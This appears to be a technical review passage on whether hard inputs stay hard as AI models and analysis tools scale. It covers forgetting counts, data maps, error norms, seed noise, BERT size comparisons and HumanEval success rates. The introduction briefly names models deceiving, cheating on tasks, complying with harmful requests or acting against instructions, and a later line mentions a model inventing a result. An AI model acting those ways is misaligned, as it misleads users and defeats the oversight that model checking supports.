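# Do hard inputs stay hard as AI models and analysis tools scale up?

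## What it means for an input to be hard, and to stay hard

An input is a single thing given to an AI model, such as an image to classify, a question, a prompt or a coding task. Researchers call it an example when it belongs to a dataset and an item when it belongs to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Some inputs cause a small model, a larger model and models from other developers to fail. Some inputs are hard to analyze with the tools researchers use to study what happens inside a model. How far these sets overlap, and whether they shrink as models and tools scale up, are empirical questions.

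The answer matters because developers try to reduce model errors by building bigger models and by having one model check another. Neither remedy would work on a fixed set of inputs that resisted every model and every tool, because the larger model and the checking model would both fail on them. Benchmark cleaning has a small version of this problem. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, searched fifteen older benchmarks for faulty questions by giving each question to several models and inspecting by hand any that at least one model got wrong. They note that this method misses an ambiguous question if every model happens to read it the way the answer key does. Resistant inputs would be more worrying if they were also the ones on which models behave unsafely, by complying with harmful requests, deceiving, cheating on a task or acting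 against instructions.

### Hard for which model?

An input's difficulty cannot be judged from the input alone. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) give the example of an encrypted sentence. Encryption removes none of the information the sentence carries about, say, whether its writer is pleased, but a model that cannot decrypt it can use none of that information. They therefore define difficulty by how much information a particular family of models can use, and they score a single input by how much seeing it raises the model's probability for the correct label. The score also depends on the label, the models and the surrounding data. For example, "That was great!" with the label "positive" can have one difficulty among restaurant reviews and another among film reviews.

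How much an input's difficulty depends on the model varies by dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the scores of individual inputs correlated above 0.8 between language models on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on judgments of grammar. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, used small image classifiers to compare many difficulty scores, which rank inputs from easy to hard. One shared dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores, so they seem to measure something in common. Yet for most types of score, the values for the eight images most sensitive to network design were enough to tell which of two designs had produced them.

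### The noise in a single result

Whether a model gets an input right also depends partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers and shuffles the data, and a language model usually samples its words from a probability distribution. The seed is the number that determines these random choices. Changing it barely affects a model's average score but can flip the result on a single input.

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured how much the random seed changes the predictions of BERT, an early language model. Two mid-sized copies that differed only in the seed of their last training stage gave different predictions on about 8% of inputs, although their accuracies differed by only 0.1%. When the researchers compared one mid-sized copy with one large copy, the large one appeared worse on 4.5% of inputs and better on 7%, but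 seed noise could account for much of that. To reduce the effect of this noise, they trained 50 copies at each size and recorded, for each input, the share of copies that got it right.

Agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 real software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of them on average. From the same runs, they estimated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. Setting the temperature, which controls random word choice, to zero did not remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run the model also introduce small differences. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a Qwen model started twice from the same state on an expense-reimbursement task and scored 0.80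 on one run and 0.10 on the other.

One failure is poor evidence that an input is hard. If a researcher collects every question a model missed in one run and tries them again with a new seed, the model will get some of them right without having improved. Kwok and colleagues found that scores generally vary more for harder examples, so the problem is worst where it matters most. They averaged scores over five runs and split the dataset into an easier and a harder half. When they repeated this with five other runs, between 5% and 20% of the examples switched halves. Results also depend on which questions ended up in the benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes the two sources of uncertainty: averaging over repeated answers reduces the noise on a fixed set of questions, but not the uncertainty about whether another set would have given the same result.

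### Why an input is hard

Low scores have several causes, and scaling up models does not remove all of them. The simplest cause is a wrong label. One item that Vendrow and colleagues found describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags of cookies there are, but the answer key gives 2. A better model will fail this item more reliably. Such errors are rare but concentrated among the items that measure as hardest. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of grade-school math problems from the answers of 5,000 models. About 1% of the problems had a flawed reference answer, and these were roughly two standard deviations harder than the rest, a bigger gap than for problems that need multistep bookkeeping (0.9) or a derived rate or percentage (1.2). The estimate for flawed answers rests on a dozen or so problems at most.

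An ambiguous question has more than one defensible answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", whose answer depends on whether the asker means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version. The stronger models in the paper's test, from the GPT-4.1 generation and earlier, scored roughly 10 to 15 percentage points lower on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. A larger model still can't tell which film the asker means unless it asks, and these models almost never asked.

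Missing information is a related fault. One high-school math item begins "A curve is given parametrically by the equations" and then lists the answer options without giving the equations. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible case, an item that asks for the energy of a magnetic system without fixing a convention for its units of spin. The two usual conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. Newer and harder benchmarks have such faults too. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a check of the expert-level benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, lists underspecified questions, wrong answer keys and unstated assumptions among the benchmark's recurring flaws.

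Rare cases are different, because nothing is wrong with them. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) distinguish these "atypical" inputs from mislabeled ones and from outliers that do not belong in the data. An example of an atypical input is a photograph of an ordinary object taken from an unusual angle. A developer might delete outliers but would want to collect more of the rare cases, and more data or a larger model may well help with them.

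Finally, some tasks are well posed but beyond current AI ability. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to agents of a type that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures. As of September 2026, the agents had not fully solved any of the physics problems. But AI abilities are improving, and an input that is too hard today may be routine in a year.

### Two meanings of "stay hard"

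The claim that hard inputs stay hard can mean two things. *Relative persistence* means that the same inputs remain the hardest as scale grows, even if models solve more of them. *Absolute persistence* means that the same inputs remain unsolved as scale grows.

Suppose a small model misses 300 of 1,000 inputs and a large model misses 100. If their errors were independent, the large model would miss about 10% of the small model's 300, so the two would share about 30 errors. If the small model also missed every input the large model missed, they would share 100, the most possible.

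| | Unrelated errors | Large model's errors all fall within the small model's |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that both models miss | 30 | 100 |
| Share of the large model's errors that the small model also made | 30% | 100% |
| Share of the small model's hard inputs that the large model still misses | 10% | 33% |

The right-hand column shows the strongest relative persistence possible with these error counts. Every input the large model gets wrong was already hard for the small one, so someone looking for the large model's failures could have narrowed the search to 300 inputs in advance. But the large model has solved 200 of those 300. If a third, still larger model missed only 10 inputs, all from the same 300, the overlap would again be perfect, even though 97% of the original hard inputs would have been solved. A high overlap is therefore not evidence that scaling has stopped reducing errors.

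Seed noise complicates the comparison. Suppose two training runs of the same large model, differing only in random seed, each miss 100 inputs but share only 60 of those errors. If a different model also shared 60 errors with the large one, the overlap would look modest against a maximum of 100, even though it matches the overlap between the large model's own runs. Averaging over many seeds avoids this problem. Comparing whole rankings of inputs, instead of counting right and wrong answers, also avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but the rankings need averaging too.

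### What can grow

"Scale" can refer, among other things, to the size of the model and the amount of training, or to the effort spent on each input, meaning how many attempts the model makes and how long it reasons before answering. These can fix different failures, so an input can stay hard as one kind of scale increases but become easier as the other does. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested whether language models had stored particular facts and whether they could retrieve them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but often failed to recall the obscure ones, and letting models reason first fixed a substantial fraction of these failures.

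The third quantity is the size of the tools for looking inside a model. These tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. Each layer of the network turns one long list of these numbers into the next, and the last list determines the output. Activations are not labeled with what they represent, so researchers need tools to interpret them.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact or property from a model's activations. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) used probes to read the difficulty of math and coding problems. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) placed a probe after each of several layers to find how deep in the network an image's classification was settled, and used that depth as the image's difficulty score.

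Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without first choosing a property to look for. The SAE learns a large set of features and approximates the model's activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that a person can recognize what each feature responds to. The part the sum misses is the reconstruction error, which researchers can try to reduce by having the SAE learn more features.

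### What the different kinds of evidence can settle

Training records show which examples a model learned late or learned and then forgot, but not why. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that the images networks had to memorize were a mix of atypical cases, outliers and mislabeled images. The survey *SoK* (2023) goes further, stating that mislabeled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups.

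The direct test of both kinds of persistence is to give the same inputs to models of different sizes, with several seeds at each size. This test covers only the sizes compared, and a trend across them may not continue in larger models. Repeated sampling separates tasks a model solves occasionally from tasks it never solves, though "never" is hard to establish. A model that solves a task in 1% of attempts will fail five times in a row 95% of the time.

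If models from several developers miss the same item, the quirks of one training run are unlikely to be the cause, but the item itself may be at fault. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) compares the answers of 114 models and lists three possible reasons why even very able models keep missing a reference answer: the answer is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the item is too difficult for all of them. Auditors can often determine which reason applies by checking the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Because experts' time is scarce, they tend to check only items that models miss. For four of their six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which one model had failed every attempt, so they would have missed any faulty item where that model matched the reference answer.

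Tests of probes and sparse autoencoders measure the tool's failures rather than the model's. A sparse autoencoder may reproduce the activations badly on an input that the model answers correctly, or well on one that the model gets wrong. The tool and the model must be tested on the same inputs to show whether the same ones are hard for both. Safety also has to be measured separately from accuracy, because a model that fails a physics problem may admit that it is stuck or invent a result, and its accuracy score is the same in both cases.

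## Difficulty measured while a model trains

An image classifier usually trains over many passes through its training set, called epochs. Within an epoch, the model processes the examples in small batches and adjusts its parameters after each batch. Researchers can therefore record when the model first classifies each example correctly and whether it continues to do so.

By the end of training, a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, so its final errors show little about which examples were hard to learn. Its training history is more informative, but mainly about relative persistence, meaning whether the same examples are the hardest each time.

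### Forgetting events

A network that learns one task and then a second often forgets how to do the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) looked for the same effect within a single task, reasoning that each batch is a small task of its own.

The researchers counted a forgetting event each time the model misclassified an example that it had classified correctly the last time the example came up in a batch. If an example's results over eight epochs are wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, then it has two forgetting events, in the fourth and sixth epochs. The first wrong answer doesn't count because the model had not yet learned the example. If the model learns an example and never gets it wrong again, the example is "unforgettable". An example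 that the model never learns would also have a count of zero, so the researchers treated its count as infinite and ranked it among the hardest.

The share of unforgettable examples varied widely by dataset. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images were unforgettable in all five training runs. In CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, the share was 31.3%. Unforgettable photographs tended to be typical, such as a plane in a clear sky, while the ones forgotten most often had unusual features.

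Chance explains little of this forgetting. When the researchers replaced the real training updates with shuffled ones, the model forgot examples at most twice, and usually less than once. Forgetting counts were also fairly stable across random seeds. They correlated at 0.89 on average between two CIFAR-10 runs, and at 0.976 between the totals of two groups of five runs. Many of the images that were unforgettable for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, were also unforgettable for a much simpler network.

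To find out whether the unforgettable examples mattered, Toneva and colleagues removed examples from the training set, starting with the least forgotten, and retrained from scratch. They could remove 30% of CIFAR-10 with no real loss of accuracy and 35% with a loss of less than 0.2%. Removing examples at random made accuracy drop quickly. The ranking also transferred to a larger network, which still performed almost as well as possible when trained without the 30% of images that ResNet-18 had forgotten least.

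The researchers also removed images in blocks of 5,000. For most of the range, removing a block hurt performance more if the model had forgotten its images more often. Removing the most forgotten images did less damage, which suggests that some of them were harming the model. Wrong labels are one likely reason. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the labels, the examples with changed labels became the most forgotten, and none of them was unforgettable. But adding heavy visual noise to 20% of the images produced a similar pattern, so a high forgetting count does not show whether the label or the image is at fault.

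*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) offers an explanation of why models reliably learn some examples earlier than others. Each training step averages the changes that would help the individual examples, so a change that helps many examples ends up stronger than one that helps a single example. In a toy dataset from the paper, four training examples share one useful feature, and each also has a private feature. The average change is four times as strong for the shared feature as for any private one, so the model learns the shared feature first. On this account, a rare photograph and a mislabeled one are both hard because few other examples benefit from the same changes to the model. This would also explain why the difficulty ranking holds when the random seed changes, since the data determine which examples have patterns in common.

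### Data maps

A forgetting count uses only right and wrong answers. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If this probability is p₁ after the first epoch, p₂ after the second, and so on up to the last epoch E, then:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability = √( [(p₁ − confidence)² + … + (p_E − confidence)²] / E )

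Confidence is the mean of the probability, and variability is its standard deviation. A data map plots every example by these two numbers. The table shows three invented examples with two possible answers each, so the model is right whenever the probability is above 0.5.

| Probability of the correct answer, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events | Region of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
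| 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | Easy to learn |
| 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.20, 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 2 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Never learned | Hard to learn |

"Ambiguous" here means that the model's probabilities fluctuate. The question itself may be perfectly clear.

The researchers made maps for four language datasets with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. Most examples were easy to learn, but the hard-to-learn region included plain labeling errors. In one item from WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy, yet Amy is wrongly labeled as the careless one.

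The ambiguous examples were the most useful for training. A model trained on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande scored 87.6% on a separate test of the same skill, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on everything. On new WinoGrande items, it scored slightly lower, 78.7% compared with 79.7%. But when a model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of the data, training failed and the model performed at chance. Training succeeded once the researchers replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

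Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether low confidence indicates a wrong label by flipping the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training items. They chose these from the easy region, where the original labels were probably right. After retraining, the flipped items had moved toward low confidence, and a simple classifier that used only the confidence score could separate them perfectly from the unflipped items.

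Real errors were harder to find. The same classifier flagged only 31 of about 40,000 original WinoGrande items. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample without seeing the existing labels, and judged 67% of the flagged items to be mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. If the 13% rate held across the dataset, the classifier would have missed thousands of doubtful items and caught about twenty. It did better on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, where 76% of flagged items and 4% of unflagged ones had problems.

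### Error norms, prediction depth and usable information

Forgetting counts take a long time to collect. On CIFAR-10 the ranking was usable after about 25 epochs and stable after 75. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for a score that works within the first few epochs. Their error norm measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and a perfect prediction:

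error norm = √( sum over classes of (predicted probability − target)² )

The target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With three classes, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.2 and 0.1 has an error norm of 0.37. If it gives the correct class 0.05 and a wrong one 0.9, the norm is 1.31. The researchers averaged the score over ten training runs because scores from a single network worked less well. Using the averaged score, they could discard the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

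As with forgetting, the highest-scoring images were a mixture. When the researchers trained on only 40% of CIFAR-10, the best subset excluded the roughly 500 images with the highest scores, and it excluded more when they added wrong labels. Many of the top-scoring images were outliers, had odd angles or backgrounds, or had doubtful labels.

Paul and colleagues originally reported that a related score, based on how strongly an example would change the model's parameters, could pick out useful examples before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, found that this result came from a software bug, although the rest of the work held up. In their corrected paper, Paul and colleagues report that scores from an untrained network perform poorly.

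It remains unclear whether a model must memorize examples with a high error norm. Paul and colleagues found no correlation between their scores and memorization scores for one network on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. But *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who found a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two.

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* measures an image's difficulty inside the trained network by its prediction depth. At each layer, a probe finds the 30 training images whose activations are closest to the image's and takes a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the first layer from which this vote, and every later one, matches the network's final answer. Images with a small depth also tend to be learned early in training. Depths agreed closely across random seeds, and they agreed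 better between two networks of similar design than between either of them and a very different one.

An image's depth can differ depending on whether the network has trained on it, and comparing the two depths separates kinds of difficulty. Birds in flight against a blue sky look like airplanes, so a network that has not trained on them settles early on a wrong answer. Ostriches are hard to recognize as birds without the label but easy to group with other birds once the label is available. Unclear photographs and rare subtypes are hard whether or not the network has trained on them, and its answer can depend on the random seed.

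On the 100 images most like the ostriches, the full network was right 25% of the time, but the vote after the fourth layer was right 98% of the time. The later layers had replaced correct answers with wrong ones. A model can therefore get an input wrong even when it already contains usable information about the answer. Using the earlier vote isn't a ready-made fix, because finding these images required training on their labels.

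The pointwise usable information of Ethayarajh and colleagues, the score based on how much seeing an input helps a model, requires training two copies of a model. One copy sees the inputs, and the other sees blanks and can learn only how common each label is. For an input x with correct label y:

usable information = log₂(probability of y given x) − log₂(probability of y given a blank)

With three equally common labels, the score is about 1.4 bits if the first copy gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. If the probability is only 0.05, the score is about −2.7 bits, which means the input misled the model. On three language datasets, predictions started to go wrong at around 0.5 bits. The researchers compute the score on inputs the model has not trained on, so it measures how hard an input is to answer rather than how hard it is to learn. Even so, as with the training scores, some of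 the lowest scores belonged to inputs with faulty labels. For example, a grammar test's answer key marks "Cynthia chewed." as ungrammatical, and the sentence was among the test's ten hardest items.

### How far the scores agree

By 2024 researchers had many difficulty scores but knew little about whether the scores measured the same thing. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed several scores from those runs, including forgetting counts, error norms and average loss. They also included two scores other researchers had already computed for the dataset.

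After the scores were averaged over runs, every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, gave a shared dimension that accounted for about 85% of it. This dimension weighted all the scores almost equally. Most of the remaining variation was specific to individual scores.

Individual positions in the ranking were much less stable. When the researchers averaged each score over five runs and compared the result with the average over five other runs, the median example moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places in CIFAR-10. The range covering 95% of the shifts reached 10% to 40% of the dataset, or as many as 20,000 places. Combining the scores produced a ranking about as noisy as a typical single one.

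Some of the differences between networks were more than noise. Kwok and colleagues trained 20 copies of each of several networks of different widths and depths, from two design families. For each image, they compared the change in its score between two designs with the usual variation between training runs. The scores of the eight images with the clearest changes were enough for a simple classifier to tell two designs apart. The classifier was less reliable with eight random images, and no better than chance with the eight least sensitive ones.

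Networks that differed more in size also tended to differ more in which images were hard for them, but the relationship was weak, and many pairs of similar size differed substantially. Within this range of small image networks, design therefore mattered at least as much as size. Language models of different sizes usually share a design, so comparisons between them are a separate test.

### Why a stable ranking still mislabels single examples

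Toneva and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.89 between runs and called their statistics stable. Kwok and colleagues warned that ranking single examples is error-prone. Both can be right, because a correlation describes the whole dataset. It is high when very easy examples stay far from very hard ones, even if thousands of examples in between change rank from run to run.

If scores follow a normal distribution and two runs correlate at 0.89, about 15% of examples will be in the harder half in one run and the easier half in the other. About a third of the examples in the hardest tenth in the first run will fall outside it in the second. If averaging over five runs raises the correlation to 0.976, these shares fall to about 7% and 15%. Real forgetting counts don't follow a normal distribution, since many are zero, but the estimate that 15% of examples switch halves is in line with the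 ResNet-20 experiment, where 5% to 20% did.

Easy examples' scores vary less from run to run than those of hard examples, but they are so close together that a small change can move an example past many others. The stability of an example's rank depends on how much its score varies compared with the gaps to neighboring scores, so ranks can change anywhere in the ranking.

The number of training runs needed to measure difficulty depends on how the scores will be used. A developer who removes the easiest 30% of a dataset loses little if some borderline examples end up on the wrong side of the cutoff, because those examples are nearly interchangeable. A researcher needs many runs to claim that a particular image is hard, or to follow a list of hard inputs from a small model to a large one.

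### Which kind of hardness each score detects

Even a perfectly stable score would not show why an example is hard. Seedat and colleagues tested 13 scoring methods on this point. They started from MNIST and CIFAR-10, where fewer than 0.5% of labels are wrong, and made a known share of the examples hard in one of eight ways. Then they checked how well each method found the altered examples. They ran more than 14,000 combinations of method, dataset, network and seed.

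The alterations imitated the three kinds of hardness the researchers distinguish. They assigned wrong labels either at random or by plausible confusion, such as labeling an automobile as a truck. To create outliers, they added noise, changed an image's texture, or replaced the image with something unrelated, such as a photograph among handwritten digits. To imitate rare but valid images, they shifted the picture partly out of the frame or zoomed in.

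Random wrong labels and unrelated images were the easiest to detect, while plausible wrong labels and rare valid images were much harder. This is a serious limitation because people who label images make plausible mistakes more often than random ones. Earlier tests had mostly used random mistakes, as Toneva and colleagues did when they changed labels.

Methods that follow the model's confidence during training, including data maps, performed best overall. Methods based on gradients, which measure how an example would change the model, did well when the share of hard examples was small but fell behind as it rose. Another method, which measures how far an image's activations are from those typical of its class, was particularly good at finding plausible wrong labels, since an automobile labeled "truck" still resembles other automobiles. Methods based on confidence or distance gave the most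 consistent rankings across runs. All the methods became less reliable as the share of hard examples approached half.

Differences between closely related methods were not statistically significant, so choosing a family of methods matters more than choosing a method within it. The researchers also always knew which alteration they had made. Seedat and colleagues state that none of these methods can identify which kind of hardness a new dataset contains. Someone has to inspect the examples to find out, as auditors of benchmark labels do.

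### Do the results carry over to language models?

The basic patterns carry over to language models fine-tuned as classifiers. Data maps were first made with such a model, and *SOI Matters* (Vassef, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2025) combined them with forgetting counts for BERT and a multilingual model, XLM-R. It sorted examples by how the model classified them over ten epochs, using categories such as always correct, learned late, forgotten once, forgotten repeatedly and never learned. Never-learned examples mostly fell in the map's hard-to-learn region. Forgotten examples appeared in all three regions, but more often in the ambiguous one.

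Vassef and colleagues also compared training on one task with training on two tasks together. Some examples changed category. The model could learn a sentence pair late when it trained only on that pair's task, but early when it trained on both.

More recent results are mixed. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) made data maps of training text written by the language model Gemma 27B. Some tasks produced the familiar shape, in which high confidence goes with low variability, but the easy region was empty on a grammar task that links each word to the word it depends on. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compared data maps with another way of finding label errors in Russian text. It lists repeated runs with different seeds, tests on more models and expert checks of the flagged examples as future work. Because rankings vary so much between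 runs, this work is needed before the flags on single examples can be trusted.

A language model, by contrast, may see a given passage only once or a few times during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, so there is no series of right and wrong answers to count. Researchers can instead track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tracked the loss on individual batches. The loss on a batch fell sharply once the model had trained on it and reached its lowest point about 25 steps later. It then drifted back to the level of a model that had never seen the batch. Models forget ordinary text this way as training continues, so this kind of forgetting does not show that a batch is hard.

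Loss can also depend on the order of the training data. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model, on solutions to coding problems, either in a fixed order or shuffled. Both models fit the current batch about equally well. On earlier solutions, the shuffled model kept a lower loss, while the fixed-order model's loss leveled off and then rose slowly. Only the order of the data differed, so the difficulty of the solutions cannot explain the gap.

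Forgetting can also mean that a model loses an ability during a later stage of training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) measured this for almost 30 combinations of model and training method. It recorded whether each model got each benchmark question right, then corrected the totals for chance, since a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer afterwards can look like lost knowledge. It also grouped the questions by subject, such as culture or science, to show which subjects models forget most.

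These experiments on generative models measure forgetting by batch or by subject, so they do not show whether the same individual examples are hardest in every run. The work on image classifiers showed that this was true on average. Repeating that work on a large language model would mean training it many times with different seeds and scoring every example each time. Kwok and colleagues note that even a few repeated runs may be impractical for extremely large models.

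## The same inputs given to models of different sizes

Retraining a large language model many times to see which examples it learns last takes too much compute. Researchers can instead test finished models, which takes little compute, and compare which inputs a small model and a large one get wrong. Ideally, they test several models of each size, trained with different random seeds, to average out chance differences between training runs.

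### Five sizes of BERT

Zhong and colleagues compared five sizes of BERT in this way, from BERT-mini, with 4 layers, to BERT-large, with 24. At each size, they pretrained ten models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 50 copies for each task. The three tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and whether a film review is positive.

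Even an average over 50 copies contains some noise, so the small model will look better on some inputs by luck. To measure how often this happens, the researchers mixed the two sizes. Group A contained half of the small models and half of the large ones, and group B contained the rest. The groups have the same makeup, so any difference between them is noise. Subtracting this noise gives a minimum for the share of inputs on which the large model is truly worse:

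share truly worse ≥ (share where small beats large by at least t) − (share where group B beats group A by at least t)

With the accuracy margin t set at 40 percentage points, the two shares on the sentence task were 4.2% and 0.35%. BERT-large was therefore worse than BERT-mini on at least about 4% of the inputs, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. For this calculation, the researchers merged the five fine-tuned copies of each pretrained model into one, because copies that share their pretraining are not independent. On about 0.5% of the inputs, all ten merged small models were right and all ten merged large ones were wrong.

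A less strict estimate treats all 50 copies as independent. By this estimate, BERT-large did better than BERT-mini on at least 21% of the inputs and worse on at least 6%. Compared with BERT-base, the second-largest size, it did better on at least 10% and worse on at least 2%.

Wrong labels could explain such declines, since a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. To check this, one of the researchers judged about 100 inputs per task without knowing which ones had declined. On the sentence task, the label was correct for 66% of the inputs with the steepest declines and for 86% of the others. It was plainly wrong for 9% and 5% respectively, and most of the remaining labels were debatable. The gap was similar on the other two tasks. Bad labels therefore account for some of the decline, but most of the inputs that declined had correct labels, and the researchers could not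 see what those inputs had in common.

Zhong and colleagues' variance figures also show that most of BERT-large's errors recur when the seed changes. A single copy misses about 16% of the sentence pairs, and two copies with different seeds share errors on about 11%. If their errors were unrelated, they would share errors on less than 3%. So roughly 69% of one copy's errors recur in another, compared with 79% for BERT-mini.

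The researchers also looked for momentum, meaning that an input that improved from one size to the next would improve again at the following size. At first they found no correlation between the gain from mini to medium and the gain from medium to large. But an input already at 100% at the medium size has no room to improve, which hides any momentum. When they compared only inputs with similar accuracy at the medium size, the correlation was positive in every group, ranging from 0.03 to 0.33. It was somewhat higher for sizes that were closer together. An input's past progress therefore weakly predicts its future progress.

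### Two programming problems

BERT's tasks have only two or three possible answers, so a model with no skill is often right. Programming problems are better for studying rare successes, because a guess almost never passes the tests. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a series of small language models and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each model generated solutions to a problem until one or two passed or it reached 10,000 attempts. Its success rate was the fraction of its attempts that passed.

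The paper gives the results for an easier and a harder problem. The last row of the table is the average of the two.

| Parameters | 0.03B | 0.1B | 0.2B | 0.5B | 0.9B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 0.4% | 5.1% | 35.1% | 36.3% | 56.8% | 79.7% |
| Harder problem | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.81% |
| Average | 0.2% | 2.6% | 17.5% | 18.2% | 28.5% | 40.3% |

Nearly all of the steady rise in the average comes from the easier problem. Between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the average rose by 22 points, of which the harder problem contributed only 0.4. Yet the harder problem's success rate rose thirteenfold over that range, while the easier problem's rate roughly doubled. A researcher who made only ten attempts at the harder problem with the largest of these models would have a 92% chance of seeing no success, and could easily conclude that scale had made no difference.

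The harder problem's early success rates are rough estimates. They probably represent 1, 3 and 13 successes in 1,600 attempts, since all the rates in the table are multiples of 1/1,600. The rise from 1 to 13 is unlikely to be luck, but its exact shape is uncertain.

Hu and colleagues describe the growth of each problem's success rate with a formula:

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants that differ between problems. A larger c means a model must be bigger before it has a realistic chance of answering correctly, and a larger α means the chance then rises faster. The formula follows from assuming that the model's loss on each piece of the correct answer falls smoothly as the model grows, and that the model must get every piece right, so the probabilities multiply.

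Fitting the formula to each problem separately, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, predicted an average HumanEval score of 5.99% for a 2.4-billion-parameter model, which matched the actual score. A single curve fitted to the average predicted 6.55%. Separate fits were closer in three of the paper's four tests, though some problems did not follow the curve.

This success doesn't show that scale eventually solves every problem. The formula's success rate always approaches 100% as N grows because the derivation assumes that a sufficiently capable model can solve the problem. A problem with a wrong answer key would break that assumption.

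### Whether the easy and hard sets overlap

Two problems can show that rates of progress differ, but not whether whole sets of inputs stay in the same order of difficulty. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared easy and hard sets of examples across three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each example was a prompt with two responses, one labeled as better. The models learned to favor the better response, and the researchers scored each example's difficulty by the loss of models that had not trained on it.

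Most examples that were easy for a smaller model were also easy for the larger ones, and most that were difficult for a larger model were also difficult for the smaller ones. This is the nested pattern that relative persistence predicts. But the researchers used a different cutoff for each size, counting the easiest 64% of examples as easy for the 3-billion-parameter model and the easiest 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, 81% of the small model's easy examples would be easy for the large one, so only an overlap well above 81% is evidence of a shared ranking.

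Gao and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment. They trained four models, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, ten times each on different subsets of the data, and recorded when the models learned to tell the better response from the worse one in each of 300 test examples. The models learned the examples in a similar order across runs and across models.

A 7-billion-parameter model benefited somewhat from training on examples in the order of difficulty measured with a 3-billion-parameter model, but less than from training with its own ranking. A small model's ranking is therefore a helpful but imperfect guide to which examples are hard for a larger one.

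### Difficulty as people judge it

Users have to guess which questions a model will get wrong, and they usually go by what seems hard to them. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested how well this works. The study covered 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT family (up to GPT-4), Meta's LLaMA family and the openly developed BLOOM family. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule.

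The researchers used surveys to score every item by the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35. Each model received the items in 15 wordings.

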